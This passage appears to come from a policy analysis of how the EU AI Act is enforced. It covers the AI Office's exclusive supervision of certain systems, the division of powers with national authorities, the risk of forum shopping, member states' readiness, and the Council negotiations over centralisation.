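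The Commission has ended other DSA cases without a fine by making a company's commitments binding. In August 2024, 105 days after the case opened, TikTok committed to withdrawing from the EU a scheme that rewarded users for watching videos. AliExpress made commitments about illegal products in June 2025, and TikTok made further commitments about its advertising database in December 2025. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission make commitments on systemic risks binding too. This may be a quicker way than a fine to change how a developer tests its models, if the commitments are specific enough for the AI Office to check.

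Christoph argues that platforms took compliance more seriously even before any of the early DSA cases ended, once they saw the Commission demanding information and publishing preliminary findings. The AI Office acted at a similar pace in its first months, sending its requests within three weeks. If it opens formal cases in December or January, it will have taken four or five months, about as long as the Commission took with X. Its slow start is therefore not yet a sign of under-enforcement, but its smaller staff could slow the later stages.

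### One supervisor as a target for pressure

The AI Office also differs from data protection authorities in its independence. The GDPR requires each national authority to act with "complete independence". The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also promotes the use of AI in Europe and negotiates trade agreements with the United States. Virkkunen, a politician, oversees the Office's work and announced its first requests for information in an interview.

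Critics of central supervision can therefore object that lobbyists and foreign governments need to pressure only one institution. A model provider that persuades the Commission to drop a case does not have to persuade anyone else, whereas winning over the Irish authority did not settle the WhatsApp case.

Washington has put pressure on the EU over its enforcement against American technology companies. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google in 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". In December 2025, a few weeks after the fine on X, the United States barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who oversaw the DSA, from entering the country. The Commission also wants American support for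 a global agreement on AI, which gives it another reason to avoid a confrontation with OpenAI or Anthropic.

Some evidence suggests that such pressure affects timing. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Commission was holding back its decision on X during trade talks with the United States. The Commission still fined X five months later, and it proceeded against Google despite repeated American threats. These cases suggest that pressure can delay enforcement without preventing it, but they do not show whether pressure has kept the Commission from opening other cases.

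Defenders of the arrangement can answer that a single supervisor is easier to hold to account, because it is clear who is to blame when the AI Office is slow. Members of the European Parliament can question Virkkunen, and one of them obtained the AI Office's staff numbers this way. Campaigners addressed their appeal for firm enforcement to her and to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Under the GDPR, responsibility for a weak outcome can be hard to assign when one authority drafts a decision and others amend it.

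A single supervisor is also harder to pressure. A company cannot threaten to move to a more lenient one, and a foreign government cannot single out one small member state. Ireland, for example, relies heavily on American technology companies for jobs and tax revenue, so it has more to lose from a dispute with them than the EU as a whole does.

The courts can also check the Commission, but they protect providers better than they protect the public. Someone who challenges the Commission for being too lenient has far less chance of success than a provider appealing a fine. The GDPR lets people sue an authority that fails to deal with their complaint, but the AI Act gives them no right to complain to the Commission about a model provider. The EU treaties allow legal action against an institution that fails to act, but the courts leave the Commission wide discretion over which cases it opens.

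## Which AI systems remain with national authorities

Most people encounter a general-purpose model inside a product, and the product often has a different supervisor from the model. Article 75(1) of the AI Act determines who supervises the product. Its current wording, from the AI Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), makes the AI Office the only supervisor of two groups of AI systems.

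One group consists of systems built on a general-purpose model by the same provider that developed the model. Two companies count as the same provider if they belong to the same undertaking, as a parent and its subsidiary do. The other group consists of systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the DSA, whoever made the model.

National authorities keep four kinds of system even when the model and the system come from the same undertaking:

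- Systems "related to products covered by the Union harmonisation legislation listed in Annex I", which means EU safety laws for goods such as lifts and medical devices.
- Systems "referred to in point 2 of Annex III", which covers critical infrastructure such as electricity supply and road traffic.
- Systems "provided by law enforcement authorities, border management authorities and financial institutions", insofar as they fall under Article 74(6).
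- Systems in point 8 of Annex III "as regards the administration of justice", such as tools that help judges research the law. Point 8 also covers tools for influencing elections, but those stay with the AI Office.

The exception for police, border and financial bodies is unclear because it refers to Article 74(6), which covers only financial institutions. Law enforcement and border control fall under Article 74(8), so a literal reading would leave a police force's own system outside the exception. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union probably meant the reference to limit only the exception for financial institutions, since they explain in recital 31 that national authorities should remain responsible where a sector has its own supervision.

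The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's undertaking. National authorities supervise every other organisation that uses these systems.

### Five products and their supervisors

The table applies these rules to five products. In each case the Commission also supervises the provider of the underlying model.

| Product | Who supervises its provider | Who supervises an organisation using it |
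|---|---|---|
| A model maker's own chatbot | The AI Office | National authorities, if the user is an outside company |
| A hiring tool that a software firm builds on a licensed model | National authorities where the tool is sold | National authorities |
| The same hiring tool, sold by the model maker to an outside employer | The AI Office | National authorities |
| An assistant built into a designated platform | The AI Office | The AI Office if the platform's own undertaking provides the assistant, otherwise national authorities |
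| A model maker's diagnostic software, sold as a medical device | National authorities | National authorities |

The two hiring tools may be identical, yet they have different supervisors. In February 2026, Germany objected that responsibility would depend arbitrarily on who developed the model and not on the risk of the system (Council of the European Union, *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text*, 2026).

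Supervision can also be split within a single case. When a French supermarket uses the model maker's tool to choose staff, the AI Office checks whether the model maker designed the tool properly, and a French authority checks whether the supermarket uses it properly. If the tool rejects applicants unfairly, both may have to investigate to establish who was at fault.

An AI assistant inside a platform falls under both the AI Act and the DSA, which the Commission enforces. Under recital 32, the Commission should look first at the risk assessments and audits that the DSA already requires of the platform, although the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. The Commission may use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

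### Companies that modify a model

A software firm can change its supervisor by modifying the model it licenses enough to become the provider of the modified version. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this generally happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^24 operations, the firm would have to use more than 10^24. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adapts a model to a task with a little extra training, uses far less.

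A firm that passes this threshold comes under the Commission's supervision as a model provider. If it also sells a hiring tool built on the modified model, it has arguably developed both, so supervision of the tool would move from national authorities to the AI Office. This is an inference, because Article 75 does not mention modified models. Few firms would spend so much on computing just to change supervisors, but more may pass the threshold for commercial reasons. The Netherlands expects smaller organisations to find it increasingly easy to develop general-purpose models, which would steadily expand the AI Office's remit.

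An employer that turns a model maker's general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a new high-risk system under Article 25. National authorities supervise the tool because the model and the system then come from different undertakings. The chatbot's maker must give the employer technical documentation and access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.

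### How the AI Office and national authorities work together

Articles 75a to 75d give the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises. It can demand information, enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to correct or withdraw a system. It can also close a case by making the company's commitments binding, as it can with models that pose systemic risk. Fines follow the general scale in Article 99, up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover or €35 million for a banned practice and 3 per cent or €15 million for most other breaches. To force a company to comply, the AI Office can impose daily payments of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily income or turnover. It can recover the full cost of its work from companies that broke the rules, so this part of its work depends less on the EU budget.

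Members of the public have a stronger position with AI systems than with models, because the AI Office can act on a complaint from anyone under Article 85 about a system it supervises.

A national authority that suspects a breach in one of these systems cannot open its own case against the provider, but it can send the AI Office a reasoned request through its country's single point of contact. The request names the provider, sets out the facts and identifies the rules the authority thinks the provider broke. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and, within four months, say whether it will use its powers and, if not, why.

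The AI Act does not give the case back to the national authority if the AI Office declines it. The Netherlands warned of this gap in its February comments, and the data protection authorities raised it too, according to Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The four-month deadline makes a refusal visible but does not fill the gap. Like the German regulators in the WhatsApp case, a national authority depends on another authority to investigate, but it has no body like the EDPB to take a dispute to.

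The AI Office also helps national authorities. A French authority examining a hiring tool may need information about its underlying model, which the tool's provider may not have. If the authority has made all reasonable efforts to get the information and failed, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it under Article 75(3). The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

National authorities assist with inspections on their territory, if necessary by calling the police. Some countries require a judge's permission to enter premises. The judge can check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot question whether the investigation is necessary. The AI Office can also ask a national authority to carry out an inspection for it.

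The authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based receives copies of information requests, details of serious incidents and advance notice of inspections, but it cannot decide or block the case. The rule on incidents may send information to the wrong authority. If a high-risk system sold by a company in Dublin injures someone in Porto, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority, although the Portuguese one has more reason to follow up. Portugal had asked during the negotiations how such incidents would be coordinated. The AI Office must notify the authorities in the countries affected before it bans or withdraws a system there.

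### Could forum shopping return?

A model maker could try to avoid the AI Office by separating its product from its model. Poland warned that companies might set up formally separate but fully dependent firms to do this. The term "same undertaking" is meant to cover such firms, but the Act does not define it. Czechia asked for a definition, and Italy suggested referring to a "group" instead. EU competition law treats companies as one undertaking when one has decisive influence over the other, and the courts would probably start from that test. It would be harder to apply to a joint venture between two equal partners.

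The model maker could instead license its model to a truly independent company that sells the product. National authorities would then supervise the product, but the model maker would give up control of it and the Commission would still supervise the model. The company could not pick a lenient authority either, since the authorities in every country where it sells the product can act.

A strict authority can also affect other countries. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a breach can require the provider to correct it throughout the EU. If the provider does not, the authority can restrict the system in its own country and notify the others. If neither another authority nor the Commission objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must act on it. If either objects, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified.

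Territorial supervision should therefore resist forum shopping about as well as central supervision does. It also allows other authorities to act when one country's authority is passive. But the 27 countries may interpret the rules differently, or each may wait for another to do the work. A small firm selling across the EU may also face questions from several authorities at once.

Providers have more choice when a high-risk system needs outside certification, because they can generally use any suitable body in the EU and might look for an undemanding one. This opportunity is limited because providers assess most of the systems listed in Annex III themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, outside certification applies to some biometric systems and to products that already need it under other EU laws. A market surveillance authority can still act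 against a certified system.

For systems under the AI Office, the provider applies to the Commission, which must have a certification body carry out the tests on its behalf. The Act does not explicitly say who selects the body, but the Commission presumably does, since it delegates the work. Spain had warned that the Commission's independence could suffer if it both certified and policed the same systems. The final text partly addresses this concern by requiring the Commission to delegate the tests, whereas the draft only allowed it to.

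Companies have the most freedom when they choose a regulatory sandbox. Each member state must have at least one operating by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with other states. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is protected from fines under the AI Act, and participation has the same legal effect throughout the EU. A developer could reasonably apply wherever it expects the most accommodating guidance. But the authority it chose would advise it only for a limited period before its product reaches the market, and would not become its permanent supervisor. The AI Office can set up its own sandbox for the systems it supervises. Those systems appear to be excluded from national sandboxes, which the Act describes as being for systems that member states supervise.

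### Which national authorities were ready

Territorial supervision depends on national authorities, which member states had to appoint by 2 August 2025. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine countries that had appointed both required authorities: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another twelve, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, had made only partial progress, and six had appointed none. An undated list in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* gives contact points for only eight countries, three of them provisional, but it omits Denmark and Finland, where national laws were already in force.

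The number of appointed authorities had probably grown by December 2026. Poland's lower house had passed its law in June, and Germany's bill was before parliament. But *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) described member states on 1 September as still setting up their arrangements. Appointment is also little evidence that an authority has the staff to investigate. Ireland, for instance, has given the task to 15 existing bodies.

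For now, these authorities can enforce only a limited set of rules. They can act against practices that the Act has banned since February 2025, such as inferring employees' emotions from their faces in most circumstances. The transparency rules, which have applied since August 2026, require chatbots to make clear that people are dealing with AI, for example, and deployers to label deepfakes. Since 2 December 2026, the authorities have also been able to act against systems that breach the new bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Providers and deployers must also support their staff in learning about AI.

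The stricter rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A French authority can already stop a hiring tool that reads emotions from video interviews, but it cannot yet use the AI Act to demand representative training data or proper human oversight. Even after December 2027, a tool already on the market by then is exempt until its provider significantly changes the design, so providers may gain more from launching early than from choosing a country.

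### The negotiation over centralisation

Governments disagreed about how much supervision to hand to the AI Office. In the Council of the European Union document, Spain raised no objection to the central clause. Germany supported central supervision of AI on very large platforms and of systems built by the makers of models with systemic risk. It accepted that this could relieve national authorities, but wanted financial supervisors to keep their role. The Netherlands feared that the AI Office would lack expertise in particular fields and might inspect courts or police forces. Estonia questioned whether exclusive powers were compatible with the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot act well enough on their own.

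Austria argued that an authority overseeing police, border and judicial AI systems must be independent, with no political functions, and it thought no EU authority could meet this condition. Because Austria objected to the Commission as supervisor, more staff or funding for the AI Office would not have addressed its concern.

Ireland's proposal would have done the most to bring back forum shopping. Ireland wanted the AI Office to supervise AI on very large platforms only if the authority in the platform's home country had not acted on the same infringement. It presented this as a way to protect the country-of-origin principle and match the division of powers under the DSA. Because many of the largest platforms have their European headquarters in Dublin, the Irish authorities would often have had the first chance to act, and a platform could have changed its first supervisor by moving its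 headquarters. The final text makes the AI Office the only supervisor of these systems.

The compromise met several of the other concerns by keeping outside deployers under national supervision, as the Netherlands wanted, and by adding the exceptions for finance, policing and justice. The European Parliament adopted the text with this division of powers on 16 June 2026, and the Council adopted it on 29 June.

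In a joint opinion of January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPB and EDPS, 2026) asked the legislators to state in the articles that the AI Office would not supervise AI used by EU institutions, which the EDPS already supervises. The legislators put the exclusion in recital 31 instead. The two bodies also noted that the draft did not provide for data protection authorities to take part in the AI Office's sandbox, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. The final text requires the AI Office to cooperate closely with the relevant authorities when a sandbox also tests compliance with other EU laws.

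### Personal data still follows the GDPR

Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR's lead-authority rule in place. Italy's data protection authority began investigating ChatGPT in 2023, before OpenAI set up its Irish company. By the time the Italian authority concluded its investigation in December 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority under that rule, so the Italian authority sent it the file to examine any continuing infringements.

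ChatGPT therefore has two main supervisors in the EU. If OpenAI fails to tell users that they are talking to a machine, the AI Office deals with it under the AI Act. If OpenAI trains the underlying model unlawfully on Europeans' personal data, the Irish authority leads the case.
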